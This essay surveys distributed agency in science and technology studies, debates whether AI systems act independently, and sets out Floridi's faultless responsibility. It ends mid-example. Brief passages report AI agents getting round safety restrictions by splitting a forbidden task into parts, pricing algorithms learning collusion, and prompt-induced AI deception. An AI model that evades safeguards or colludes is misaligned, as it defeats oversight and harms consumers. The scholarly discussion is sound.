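# Distributed agency in science and technology studies, and the dispute over AI as an independent agent

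## How people and machines act together: Latour's account and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's

Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make science and technology and how societies use them. Sociologists of scientific knowledge did much to build the field, and by the mid-1990s, as Shapin reported in *Here and Everywhere* (1995), leading American universities were running programmes in it, several with generous funding from the National Science Foundation. One of the field's lasting disputes concerns agency, the capacity to act. Many STS scholars hold that several people and things produce an action together, a view called distributed agency. The dispute now has practical relevance because software companies sell "AI agents", systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools to affect the world, and people often describe these systems as acting on their own. If the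 distributed view is right, that description leaves out much of what produces the action.

On the ordinary view, only beings with intentions act. The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who propose an alternative, sum up the ordinary view in *Technik und Handeln* (2002) ("Technology and Action"): people act, machines merely function. This view has much in its favor. It makes sense to ask a driver why she braked, but not to ask the brake. The view also ties action closely to blame, as most people want.

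Responsibility, accountability and liability are distinct, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility means being open to moral praise or blame, accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct, and liability means owing someone a legal remedy. A theory of who or what took part in an action does not by itself establish responsibility, accountability or liability for it.

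### The gun and the speed bump

The best-known attack on the ordinary view comes from actor-network theory (ANT), the approach of Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, which traces how people and things jointly bring about an outcome. *What has become of critique* dates its emergence from STS to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Latour's standard illustration, in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his *Pandora's Hope* (1999), starts from the American dispute over gun control. Campaigners say that guns kill people, since the weapon turns a citizen who might only have been angry into a criminal. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people. In its view, the person holding the gun was good or bad all along, and the gun just makes the killing quicker.

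In Latour's account, a person has a goal, such as revenge, but something blocks it, perhaps a lack of strength, so the person makes a detour and picks up a gun. If the original goal survives the detour unchanged, the gun was a tool and the Association is right. If the gun's possibilities take over entirely, the campaigners are right. Latour thinks that more often a new goal appears that matches neither starting point. Someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill because they are holding a gun. He calls this drift of goals translation, and it alters both parties. The person becomes someone else by holding the gun, and a sporting gun becomes a weapon in that person's hand. The actor that does the shooting is a composite of the two, a "citizen-gun" or "gun-citizen".

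Latour concludes from this: "Responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants." His argument is about what causes a killing, and it does not show that a gun can be blamed, could justify itself or owes anyone compensation. Latour also allows that one participant may be the prime mover. He denies only that naming the prime mover is enough to explain the action.

Latour prefers the word "actant" to "agent" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. In *Vibrant Matter* (2010), the political theorist Jane Bennett reports the accompanying rule that a researcher should infer what an actant can do from its performance rather than decide beforehand. Latour distinguishes mediators, which change whatever passes through them, from intermediaries, which pass it on unchanged. The same object can be an intermediary at one time and a mediator at another. While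 an overhead projector works, it is an intermediary and nobody at the lecture notices it. When it fails, repairers gather round it, and what had counted as one thing, or as nothing, turns out to be a lens, a bulb and many other parts, and the lecture depends on each of them. In these terms, the Association treats the gun as an intermediary, whereas Latour argues that it is a mediator.

To treat humans and things symmetrically, a researcher starts without assuming that humans have purposes and things are merely causes. She describes both in the same vocabulary and follows whatever makes a difference. She may end up with clear-cut subjects and objects, but she does not begin with them. In *On recalling ANT* (1999), Latour called this a crude method for learning from the people under study and denied that it had ever been a theory of what society consists of. But if everything that makes a difference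 is an actant, finding that a machine is an actant does not distinguish it from a doorstop.

Latour treats people and things symmetrically without treating them as the same, as his example of a speed bump on a campus road shows. Drivers who slow down for a sign do so out of conscience, for the students' sake, whereas those who slow down for a bump do so out of self-interest, to protect the car's suspension. They can ignore the sign but not the bump. From her window, the chancellor sees cars slow down in both cases. Latour says that the engineers have delegated their programme to the bump. French speakers call it a "sleeping policeman", but it looks nothing like a policeman, and it stays in place day and night after the people who put it there have gone home. These differences matter to the explanation because they are why the engineers chose concrete over another sign. Latour says explicitly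 that he does not want to extend subjectivity to things or treat machines as social actors.

Latour also makes a stronger claim than the speed bump example requires. He writes that purposeful action is a property of institutions, not of objects or humans, so it is airlines that fly, not Boeing 747s. His examples support the claim that people depend on institutions to do such things, but they do not show that intention lies outside the person. A reader can accept that a pilot needs an airline to cross an ocean and still think that the pilot, unlike the runway, intends to get there.

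### The objection from Bath

The harshest critics of ANT, as Latour himself remarked, were fellow sociologists of science. Harry Collins, whose group at the University of Bath gave the "Bath school" its name, and Steven Yearley made the case against it in *Epistemological chicken* (1992). The title compares the field to a game in which each player dares the next to take a more extreme position. The background to their worry was the principle of symmetry, by which sociologists already explained true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Collins read the principle strictly. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes him as saying that a sociologist should proceed as if nature had no effect on what people believe about it. This rule gave sociologists some independence, because they could study how scientists came to agree on a fact without using the fact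 to explain the agreement.

Collins and Yearley thought ANT's wider symmetry gave up that independence. They criticized Callon's study of a project to farm scallops in a French bay, in which the scallops' failure to anchor themselves counts as an action, and Latour's essay on an automatic door-closer. They argued that including the scallops as actors requires someone to say what the scallops did, and the people trained to do so are marine biologists. For the door-closer, they are engineers. A method that looked radical therefore returns the description of things to scientists and engineers, and the sociologist ends up repeating what they say.

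Callon and Latour replied in the same volume, in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992). They took the charge to be that they had brought back naturalism and technical determinism, and answered that it rests on a division they reject. They argued that Collins and Yearley assign nature to scientists and society to sociologists, so that anything taken from one side must go to the other. Callon and Latour wanted to study the work that produces this division. While researchers are still finding out whether scallops will anchor, there is no finished expert account to copy, and the observer can record how the animals, the collectors and the researchers' claims take shape together.

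The reply works well for science in the making but less well for finished devices. To say what a working door-closer contributes, an observer has to rely on someone's knowledge of springs and hydraulics, usually an engineer's. The difficulty is greater for machines whose inner workings few outsiders can inspect, so in each case analysts should answer Collins and Yearley's question about whose description they are using.

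*What has become of critique* makes a different complaint, that a vocabulary built to describe fluid associations without taking sides is poorly suited to a time of entrenched inequality and concentrated power. ANT's defenders can reply that they do want to explain lasting power, through the things that make it last. But listing a company and its customer together as actants does not show which of them could have changed the outcome.

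### Three levels of agency

Like Latour, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer did not want to decide in advance who acts, but they also wanted to recover the distinctions that his vocabulary flattens. They proposed graded agency, which Rammert presented in English in *Where the action is* (2008). The British sociologist Anthony Giddens had treated three features of action as aspects of a single concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer made them separate levels, which they admit went against his intention. Agency also varies by degree within each level.

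| Level | What it requires | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Making a difference to a state or course of events | A brief disturbance | A lasting restructuring of the activity |
| Contingency | Being able to act otherwise | Selecting from a few preset options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Intentional vocabulary serves to steer or interpret the behaviour | Others ascribe simple dispositions | Complex intentional concepts guide the behaviour |

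A cash withdrawal shows how the levels differ. It makes no difference to a bank customer whether a clerk or a cash machine counts out her notes, and at the level of causality the two do the same thing. If she then changes her mind and asks for a smaller sum, all in small notes, the clerk can do as she asks, but the machine that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had in mind in 2002 carries on with its programme. The clerk and the machine therefore differ at the level of contingency. By 2008 Rammert was crediting cash machines with more abilities. They check the customer's identity and credit line, vary the number of notes, signal misuse and stop. These abilities put them on the second level, that of contingency, but near the bottom of it, because programmers wrote every option beforehand. The 2002 essay places systems that learn, including neural networks, towards the top of that level.

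Giddens's test for the third level was whether actors can explain what they did if someone asks. The clerk, for example, can say why she refused a withdrawal. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer require only that people, or the system itself, use words such as "belief" and "intention" to steer the behaviour or make sense of it. A chess program has no will to win, but a player may find it useful to treat it as if it had one. Designers of "belief-desire-intention" agents go further and write those concepts into the algorithms, so the concepts help run the program as well as interpret it.

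People spend much of their time on the lower levels. A clerk handing over five 100-euro notes for the fortieth time that day is not reflecting on it. Rammert suggests that only about five percent of human activities involve reflected intentions. He mentions the figure in passing and gives no count to support it, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that a person at work is often on the same level as a machine doing the same job.

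The third level is the part of the model most open to objection. If the test is vocabulary, a programmer could seem to raise a thermostat to this level by naming one of its variables "desire". Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer recognize this problem and defend the test by arguing that human agency also involves ascription, the act of treating something as an agent. People infer one another's motives from outward signs, and the idea of the free individual actor developed over time. Law extended the status of a person to associations and companies, and it has changed the boundaries of criminal guilt more than once. So they ask which machines people treat as acting, in what settings and with what consequences. They add that nobody can renegotiate these conventions at will, and that scholars who ignore the settled meaning of "acting" risk playing an academic game. This is a fair account of how ascription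 works, but a defender of the ordinary view will object that the question was whether a given ascription is correct, which the account leaves open.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's argument against reserving action for humans does not depend on the third level. If action belongs to people by definition, no observation of a machine could count for or against its acting. Differences between machines are also lost, since a hammer and a program that revises its own plans both merely "function". They make a similar argument against Latour. His concept does not distinguish making a difference from being able to do otherwise, so it puts the hotel's heavy key fob, which reminds guests to return their keys, in the same class as a software agent that responds to its surroundings. Rammert adds that ANT pays too little attention to how people make sense of what they are doing. The graded model improves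 on both concepts because it can register differences that they rule out or blur before anyone has looked.

Rammert also limits when the account should be used. In the 2008 paper he sets out a separate scale, for technical objects only, that runs from passive through semi-active, reactive and pro-active to co-operative. Brakes can fall at any point on it. A plain mechanical brake is passive. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it reactive. The brakes of high-speed trains are pro-active because they start by themselves after monitoring and computing critical values. If the brakes on different wheels communicate, they form a co-operative system. Rammert says that talk of agency yields no new insight for the first two steps, and perhaps the third. A hammer makes a difference, so it still counts at the level of causality, but the language of mechanics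 already covers everything it does. Agency becomes a useful word when parts of a system can behave in more than one way, change their behaviour through interaction and look for information to select what they do next.

### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer test the idea of distributed action on a charter flight. Most people would say that the pilot flies the tourists to Tenerife. The pilot knows the destination, can intervene and has command, which is also why others can hold the pilot responsible. But pilots depend on co-pilots and on controllers on the ground, and accident reports show that whether two aircraft collide can depend on what they say to each other. The airline, rather than any of these people, chose the route and the departure time, and there would be no flight without paying passengers. So even among the humans alone, there are at least four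 possible answers to who flies the tourists: an individual, a crew, a dispersed group linked by radio, and a company.

An engineer would instead list machines, such as jet engines, rudders, radio and radar equipment, and programs, such as the autopilot, the navigation system and the reservation software. Engines and rudders pose little challenge to the ordinary view, since they work at the level of causality, where Rammert again concedes that the concept of agency adds little. The programs are harder to reconcile with it, because the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the journey, and an automatic landing system sometimes restricts what the pilot can do.

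No single answer to the question of who flies the tourists is enough on its own. "The autopilot flies the tourists" is grammatical, but the 2002 essay points out that no autopilot would do so by itself and of its own accord. "The pilot flies the tourists" leaves out most of the work. Rammert concludes that the unit of action is the hybrid constellation, his name for the mix of people, machines and programs that together carry out an action. A researcher should examine how activities are divided among the members, how tightly they are coupled and what level of agency each has at a given moment. Much of this can be observed, for example by checking whether a pilot can break off an automated sequence or whether the software can correct a pilot's mistake.

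After a plane crash, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer note, courts and accident investigators already do this kind of checking, using flight recorders to reconstruct what the pilot, software, engines, ground maintenance and air traffic control each did. They then divide responsibility more finely than the old choice between human error and technical failure would allow. The example suggests that blame can still be assigned when an action is distributed. But assigning it takes more than reconstructing events, because recorder data can show that the software pushed the nose down but not who should have prevented that.

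The constellation has its own weakness, because it has no obvious boundary. Rammert's list of participants includes the tourist office, the aviation industry and its research plans. All of them contributed to the flight in some way, and his paper gives no general rule for where to stop. In practice, the boundary depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A study of cockpit design can leave out the tourist office, but a study of why the airline flew that route in bad weather has to consider the schedule.

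Rammert has since collected and extended this work in *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology* (2025). The publisher describes it as a "post-ANT" research programme, which fits his long-standing complaint that Latour underrates sense-making. It combines the ideas of technization and the hybrid constellation, now with more emphasis on digital media. The 2002 essay had already explained technization as fixing a chain of events so that the wanted effect becomes predictable. The case studies cover driverless cars, video surveillance, air traffic control and systems of several software agents. The publisher's description offers no new definition of agency. It emphasizes how "autonomy and control are distributed and attributed", so researchers would trace a machine's independence through a particular arrangement of people and equipment.

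## Is an AI system an independent agent?

Computer scientists called programs "agents" long before firms sold them under that name. In the 1990s, the new World Wide Web gave users more information than they could handle, and researchers proposed software assistants to deal with it for them. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) collects the definitions from this period, including two from 1995 that are still used. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook applied the word to anything that an observer can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, which includes a thermostat. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings set stricter criteria. In their "weak" sense, an agent runs without direct human intervention, interacts with others, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative. In their "strong" sense, it also has something like human mental states.

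These researchers did not agree on what "autonomous" meant. For Russell and Norvig, an autonomous agent can operate successfully in many environments, given time to adapt, whoever set its goals. The roboticist Tim Smithers complained that his colleagues used the word so loosely that they could no longer tell an autonomous system from a self-regulating one. He reserved it for systems whose steering originates in the system itself. A delivery robot that finds its own way to an address its owner typed in is autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense but not in Smithers's.

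Firms later adopted the vocabulary without settling the difference. Google introduced Gemini 2.0 in 2024 as a model for a "new agentic era", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote of agents joining the workforce. In a 2023 white paper, OpenAI used "agenticness" for a helpful property that a system can have to varying degrees. Critics in and around STS object to this language on three grounds.

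### Nothing acts alone

Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, searched Latour's writings and found only one paper devoted to AI, an email exchange with the novelist Richard Powers, *A dialog with Richard Powers in Honor of HAL* (1997). Latour and Powers discussed Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Powers found the prospect of a machine passing the test unsettling, because if something mindless can imitate thought, human consciousness might also be a kind of cheating, in which people generously interpret whatever their own lower-level machinery produces.

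Latour objected that the Turing test compares an isolated person with an isolated machine, because he thought that neither exists. In his view, intelligence relies on equipment more than any other human faculty, and people and things are already too entangled to separate before the test begins. He also could not see why the person and the machine should be equal. Nobody would run a Turing test for shovelling, because people build earth-moving machines to move tons instead of kilos. He asked why anyone would conclude from such an inequality that machines are escaping human control.

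Venturini applies the argument to generative AI. He argues that today's systems exist because many unrelated things came together: text and images posted by internet users, graphics processors repurposed by engineers, a new mathematical design called the transformer, and interest rates low enough for investors to fund experiments. People collected, cleaned and labelled the training data, often for poor pay on micro-work platforms. When early models repeated racism from the web, developers added more people to judge the answers. In "unsupervised" learning, therefore, human work has moved to another stage of the process. Latour had said much the same about the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. He saw its match with Garry Kasparov as one form of *Homo sapiens* playing another, with IBM's programmers and centuries of recorded games on the machine's side.

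This is a convincing description of what AI systems depend on, but people are dependent too. Venturini himself says that a person in a city relies on water mains, food deliveries, schools and payrolls, and is no more self-sufficient than a chatbot. If such dependence rules out independent action, nobody has ever acted independently. A critic who thinks people can act independently despite it needs some other reason to deny that an AI system can.

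Venturini also concludes that people who fear a rogue machine will look for an engineer to unplug it, while people who worry about the industry around the machine will turn to laws, economic incentives and political pressure. He is mainly concerned that advertising-funded platforms will steer what generative AI produces. But the two worries are compatible, because a system can be thoroughly embedded in a company's business and still do something that nobody in the company wanted.

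### Autonomy as a product of arrangements

In *Human–machine autonomies*, Suchman and Weber (2016) propose treating autonomy as an effect of practices and ways of speaking that join humans and machines or set them apart. They were writing about weapons that identify targets and open fire without human deliberation. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and people to account for killings, so it matters where the human part of the system ends. Suchman and Weber trace the idea of autonomy to the Enlightenment picture of the self-governing individual. They argue that cybernetics and behaviour-based robotics challenged that picture and then rebuilt it in the design of their machines. On their alternative account, autonomy and responsibility always exist within a particular configuration of people and equipment.

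An American missile test illustrates this. *Crossing the line*, a Geographical Imaginations blog post about a draft of the chapter, quotes a New York Times report on the test. A bomber launched an experimental anti-ship missile off Southern California. Pilots directed it at first, but halfway to the target it cut communication with its operators, selected one of three ships and hit an unmanned freighter. The Pentagon maintained that the missile was only semi-autonomous because humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. Mark Gubrud, a physicist and critic of such weapons, called it AI outside human control.

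Both descriptions fit part of the flight. People wrote the software, put the ships in place and launched the missile, but nobody could redirect it once the link was down. Suchman and Weber's approach handles this better than a simple label because it lets an observer describe how much control people had at each stage and identify who designed the flight so that their control would end halfway.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's three levels of agency allow a more exact description. At the level of causality, the missile made a difference because it struck a ship. At the level of contingency, it had three options and took one. Its degree of agency at that level depends on whether engineers had fixed the selection rule beforehand or the software could revise it in flight, which the developers would not say because the information was classified. At the level of intentionality, the reporter's word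 "decided" is a convenient summary of the missile's behaviour, but nothing in the public account shows that the software used concepts such as belief or intention.

The relational view has a limit, though, because a part can have a capacity of its own even if it can exercise that capacity only within a larger arrangement. A key opens a door only if the lock matches, but the shape that lets it turn the lock is the key's own. Similarly, the test range explains why the missile had three ships to select from, while the missile's sensors and software explain why it hit that one.

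Suchman and Weber do not deny that humans and machines differ, but they want analysts to recognize how closely the two work together in war. They also want analysts to distinguish human agency clearly enough for law and ethics to hold people accountable. In *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber extend the criticism to opponents of these weapons. They doubt that campaigners can secure human autonomy simply by demanding meaningful human control, since that demand also treats autonomy as something that either humans or machines have on their own.

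### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle go further than either of these arguments. They hold that agency is a status people grant one another in social life, and that it therefore makes no sense to ask how much of it a model contains. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency is not a quantity anyone can measure.

To show how computer scientists had thought about agency, they searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most-cited works and followed the citations in both directions. They chose six definitions, published between 1993 and 1997, as exemplary, and used a grid to compare them. They adapted the grid from the work of N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who study language and social interaction. It records whether a definition locates agency in an individual or distributes it among several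 participants. It also has three entries for flexibility (controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react) and three for accountability (being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act).

All six definitions include control and composition. Five place agency in the individual and include no accountability. The sixth comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher on systems of interacting programs, who argued in 1994 that autonomy is a social notion. His definition is the only one to include anticipation. It also includes accountability in the form of obligation, under which an agent that has benefited from another's action may owe a favour in return.

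The result is useful but limited evidence about vocabulary. Six texts that two researchers picked as exemplary cannot show how common a view was. Some of the coding is also debatable. Smithers's definition was coded as individual, although he described being an agent as the result of "an ongoing interaction". Russell and Norvig refer to what an observer can view as perceiving and acting, which leaves some room for the observer to ascribe agency. More importantly, Timaite and Castelle had made accountability part of the concept of agency before they began. The engineers left it out, which shows that they meant something else by the word, but not that their programs could not act.

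Studies of users give the ascription view better support. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment by Fabian Anicker and a colleague in which some people who talked with ChatGPT came away regarding it as an agent and others did not. The software was the same for everyone, so whether someone calls it an agent must depend partly on that person. Official permission works in a similar way. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate, and withdrawing a permit does not in itself change a car's software.

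Timaite and Castelle then ask whether users would blame an AI agent for a failure, accept its explanation of its own conduct, or give it a present and expect one back. They expect at least some of these questions to sound absurd. But the questions test whether the system has a place in human social life, not whether it acts. A fox acts, even though nobody would expect a present from it. Dung gives a further reason to keep the two issues separate in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He sets aside research on when people ascribe agency to machines because superficial features, such as a robot's appearance, strongly influence what people say. Such research can explain why a friendly face makes a robot seem more like an agent, but judging that reaction to be a mistake also requires some idea of what the robot can do.

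### The case for artificial agents

The best case for AI as an independent agent concedes the points that critics find easiest to attack. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) denies that language models think, reason or understand, but argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A sea wave also makes a difference, but it can make only that difference, while a system trained by reinforcement learning can improve what it does in response to results. This distinction answers the complaint that "actant" covers a machine and a doorstop alike, and it falls roughly where Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer put their second level.

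Some of Floridi's examples from March 2023 are dated, such as models failing at simple arithmetic or being unable to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Models have become far more capable since then, although they still get some very easy problems wrong. Their progress strengthens his claim that AI can act successfully, but makes his claim that it has no intelligence harder to defend. He still makes both claims in the abstract of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. It suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether AI "really" thinks. His thesis also doesn't imply that they are independent. In the 2023 article, Floridi expects people to work as "shepherds of AI systems", in charge of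 this new form of agency.

Dung addresses the question about kinds by describing a system's agency as a profile on five dimensions, each a matter of degree.

| Dimension | What it involves | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and maintaining them against disturbance | Choosing actions by calculating the value of their likely outcomes |
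| Autonomy | Starting to act without someone else's prompting | Relying on learning more than on what the designer built in |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | Acting on the physical world with no human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching later ones | Keeping to coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Holding beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons so as to endorse or revise them |

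Dung says that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. A robot that moves at random might start its own movements and knock things over, but its activity would serve no purpose. Above that minimum, one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one, so two systems often cannot be ranked. This approach partly answers Ahearn's objection, because it gives up the idea of a single amount of agency but keeps comparisons that researchers can check.

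Researchers can check some aspects of agency by experiment. Psychologists train an animal to work for a food, then make the food unappealing and see whether the animal stops working for it straight away. An animal that stops was responding to the value of the outcome, while one that carries on was following a habit. Dung proposes to use such tests on artificial systems and to inspect their algorithms as well. He also sets a much higher bar for intentionality than Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do. In his view, a program is not an intentional agent just because people find it convenient to describe it in terms of beliefs.

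Two of Dung's dimensions, autonomy and efficacy, partly support the critics, however. He defines both by how little other people intervene, so a system's score depends partly on its surroundings. He wrote that ChatGPT acts only when someone sends it a prompt, and that a language model without additions affects nothing directly because it only produces text. Developers can change both facts without retraining the model. A short script that keeps sending the model new prompts raises its autonomy, and a connection to a user's calendar or code raises its efficacy. In such a case, the model, script, tools and permissions gain agency as a combined system, which is close to what Suchman and Weber would say.

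The criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli also uses actor-network theory, but he argues for the opposite conclusion from the critics. In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he urges criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool and to recognize AI agents as entities with agency. He divides that agency into a computational dimension (deciding, planning and learning without continuous instruction), a social dimension (influencing others and forming relationships with them) and a legal dimension (possible status as a bearer of rights and duties). He accepts that AI currently has no legal personhood.

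Actor-network theory supports Campedelli's argument less than he suggests. It treats humans and things symmetrically, so a study of crime based on it could include door locks as readily as AI agents. Campedelli distinguishes today's agents from older statistical programs by their ability to communicate, plan and perceive their surroundings, which is an argument about what the systems can do. Timaite and Castelle distrust the theory because granting agency to things may draw attention away from the people with power over them. They make the same criticism of AI firms' talk of agents, which they think can shift blame from companies and developers.

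### Dependence and explanation

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a system depends on others to exist and run with the claim that its own workings do not explain what it does. Latour and Venturini make a very good case that AI systems are dependent, but the second claim does not follow from the first. A pilot learned to land from instructors and needs a runway that other people maintain, but her skill still explains why she lands smoothly in a crosswind where a novice would bounce.

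To find out how much an AI system depends on people, an investigator could ask who supplies what it needs and what happens when they stop. For example, how long would the system keep running if nobody paid for its computing or repaired its servers, and does it use its own money and credentials or its user's? Venturini's evidence about data workers and raters is evidence of this kind. A program that could earn enough to pay for its own hosting would depend on its makers much less than present products do, though it would still need a power grid.

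Researchers can use controlled comparisons to investigate what explains an AI system's behavior. They can give two models the same instructions, tools and permissions. If the models behave differently, the cause lies in the models, regardless of who trained them. Researchers can also keep the model the same and change its surroundings. The dispute over deceptive AI depends on comparisons of this kind. Timaite and Castelle criticize experiments in which researchers tell a model in the prompt that it wants to achieve an aim that requires deceiving someone. They argue that the researcher has then treated the model as an agent before the test begins. They have a point, and researchers can test how far it applies by removing that sentence from the prompt. If the deception disappears, the prompt explained much of it. If it persists under many neutral wordings in one model but not in another, the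 prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

Such comparisons explain differences between cases without dividing an action into shares. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, and no experiment will show that the match contributed sixty percent of it. So a finding that the model made the difference is compatible with the distributed view, unless that view also means that every participant mattered equally or in the same way.

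Campedelli lists a case from the German petrol market in which pricing algorithms independently learned to keep prices at a collusive level, without any explicit human intention to break the law. On Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale, the programs rank well above a cash machine because they learned a strategy that nobody had written for them. But a single program cannot collude, so to find out what kept prices high, an economist would have to replace one seller's algorithm with a fixed rule and see whether the pattern survived. Campedelli also reports an experiment in which several AI agents got round their safety restrictions by dividing a forbidden programming task into parts. No person was directing events in either case, but "independent agent" is still a poor description because the outcome came from the way the programs interacted.

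Who can make these comparisons depends on access. Anyone can reword a prompt to a public chatbot, and researchers who can download a model can alter and retrain it. For a closed commercial system, usually only the developer can find out how the model would behave after different training. Outsiders who want to know how much the model's workings explain its behavior therefore have to rely on the company's tests or persuade the company to give them access.

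## Floridi's proposal: everyone who contributed is responsible by default

Even a complete explanation of a harm does not determine who should answer for it. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposes that when several agents together cause a harm none of them intended, each is fully responsible for it by default. He calls this faultless responsibility.

Floridi came to distributed agency through logic and moral philosophy rather than STS. Latour and Rammert studied how people and things carry out an action together, while Floridi asked how acts that are innocent individually can add up to something wrong.

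### Small acts that add up

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, explains distributed morality by comparing it with distributed knowledge, a standard notion in the logic of knowledge. Suppose one person knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has it, but they could work it out by pooling what they know. Likewise, in distributed morality, acts that are morally neutral or nearly so combine into something good or bad, which Floridi calls a distributed moral action.

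Floridi's proposal requires some acts to be morally neutral. If acts are judged by their consequences, hardly any are neutral, since even the way someone scratches her head has some effect. Floridi therefore proposes two thresholds, one for good and one for harm, and treats an act whose effects stay below them as morally negligible. In most of his examples, small acts together do enough good to cross the threshold. The Co-operative Bank in Britain gave a charity 25 pence for every £100 that customers spent on a linked credit card. No single purchase mattered much, but the Oxfam cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Floridi does not say how high the thresholds should be and admits that deciding this is a serious difficulty.

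The comparison with knowledge shows that a group can have something its members lack. But the pair can know where the car is without each person knowing it, so Floridi needs a separate argument for his later claim that each contributor is responsible for the whole outcome.

### Why intention finds nobody

In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), Floridi supposes that Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause C. It does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause C. Floridi describes conventional ethics as mainly a way to praise and blame individuals. Intentions matter in it, he says, because punishing people for things they never intended would be as arbitrary as punishing them at random. Since nobody intended C, nobody is responsible for it under conventional ethics, however bad it is.

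The argument's logic is sound, but its view of conventional ethics is too narrow. People readily blame a careless driver who meant no harm. If Bob should have found out what Alice was doing, he was negligent, and we can blame him under an ordinary moral theory. The argument is most persuasive where no contributor could reasonably have foreseen how their actions would combine.

Floridi's solution is to begin with whoever or whatever the action affects, rather than with the agent or the action itself. He illustrates this with a vending machine, which has a few possible states and moves between them when someone puts in a coin or presses a button. If one state is good and another bad, an observer can tell whether things have got worse without knowing who pressed what, or why. Floridi leaves the question of which states are good to a separate theory of value, and he acknowledges that his mechanism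 would work just as well for a group steering towards a bad state.

### The five steps

Investigators first identify the distributed moral action, then the network of agents that caused it. Third, they treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible, rather than dividing responsibility among them. Fourth, they correct the outcome using laws, codes of conduct, incentives or social pressure. Finally, they repeat these four steps until the outcome is acceptable.

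Floridi bases the third step on back propagation, a method for training neural networks. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards and adjusts the connections that produced it. Floridi pictures a society as a network of this kind, with history as its input and the distributed action as its output. The analogy fails at an important point, because back propagation corrects each connection according to how much a small change in it would alter the error, while Floridi's default treats everybody alike.

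Floridi borrows the idea of strict liability from law, where it requires no proof of fault and applies most often to animal keepers and makers of defective products. He calls it an inspiration more than a template, because his subject is moral responsibility, which may or may not lead to a legal penalty. He assigns that responsibility to the individual agents rather than transferring it to the group.

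His third source is the concept of common knowledge from logic, in which everyone in a group knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create it. If all the agents know beforehand that each of them will be held responsible for C, they may restrain themselves and one another, and C may never happen.

The default does not apply to an agent that shows it took no part in the interactions that led to C. Floridi also allows for degrees of responsibility, in proportion to how far each agent was able to avoid the outcome.

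### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi draws on two Dutch Supreme Court cases. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side if they endanger nobody. In 1948, Floridi reports, the court held that when a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible for the breach, because any of them can easily end it. The other case concerned the river Merwede, where up to three boats could moor side by side outside the harbours. A fourth tied up alongside, and in 1931 the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to end the breach.

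Every cyclist and every boat was necessary to the breach, so causal contribution cannot explain why the rulings differ. The court based both rulings on how easily each party could have corrected the situation. Floridi concludes that applying his default requires judgment, which courts already exercise. But the rulings fit at least as well with a different rule, that people are responsible for what they could easily have corrected.

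*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses a rule of roughly this kind, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy, at some point in the process, to prevent the outcome. This is a yes-or-no test, so it could hold responsible a moored boat that was able to cast off only with great trouble, which the Dutch court excused. The rule can also leave nobody responsible. In the paper's example, a president authorises a launch and at least one of the officers decides not to turn the key. No one person could have ensured the launch, so nobody is responsible for its failure. Floridi's default closes that gap because it requires only that an agent helped to cause the outcome.

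### An invented example: four suppliers

A hypothetical hospital buys a system to read referral letters and book appointments for urgent patients. One supplier provides the scanner software, a second the language model that picks out the diagnosis, a third the program that ranks urgency and a fourth the booking software. If any part fails, the patient gets no appointment in time. The hospital wants to lose at most 1% of urgent letters, and writes that limit into each of the four contracts. Each supplier's part fails only 0.5% of the time, which is better than its contract requires, and the failures are independent. The chance that a letter gets through all four parts is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 98%, so the hospital loses about 2% of its urgent letters even though every supplier has kept to its contract.

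| Failure rates of the parts | Failure rate of the whole |
|---|---|
| All four at 0.5% | 1.99% |
| One supplier eliminates its failures, three stay at 0.5% | 1.49% |
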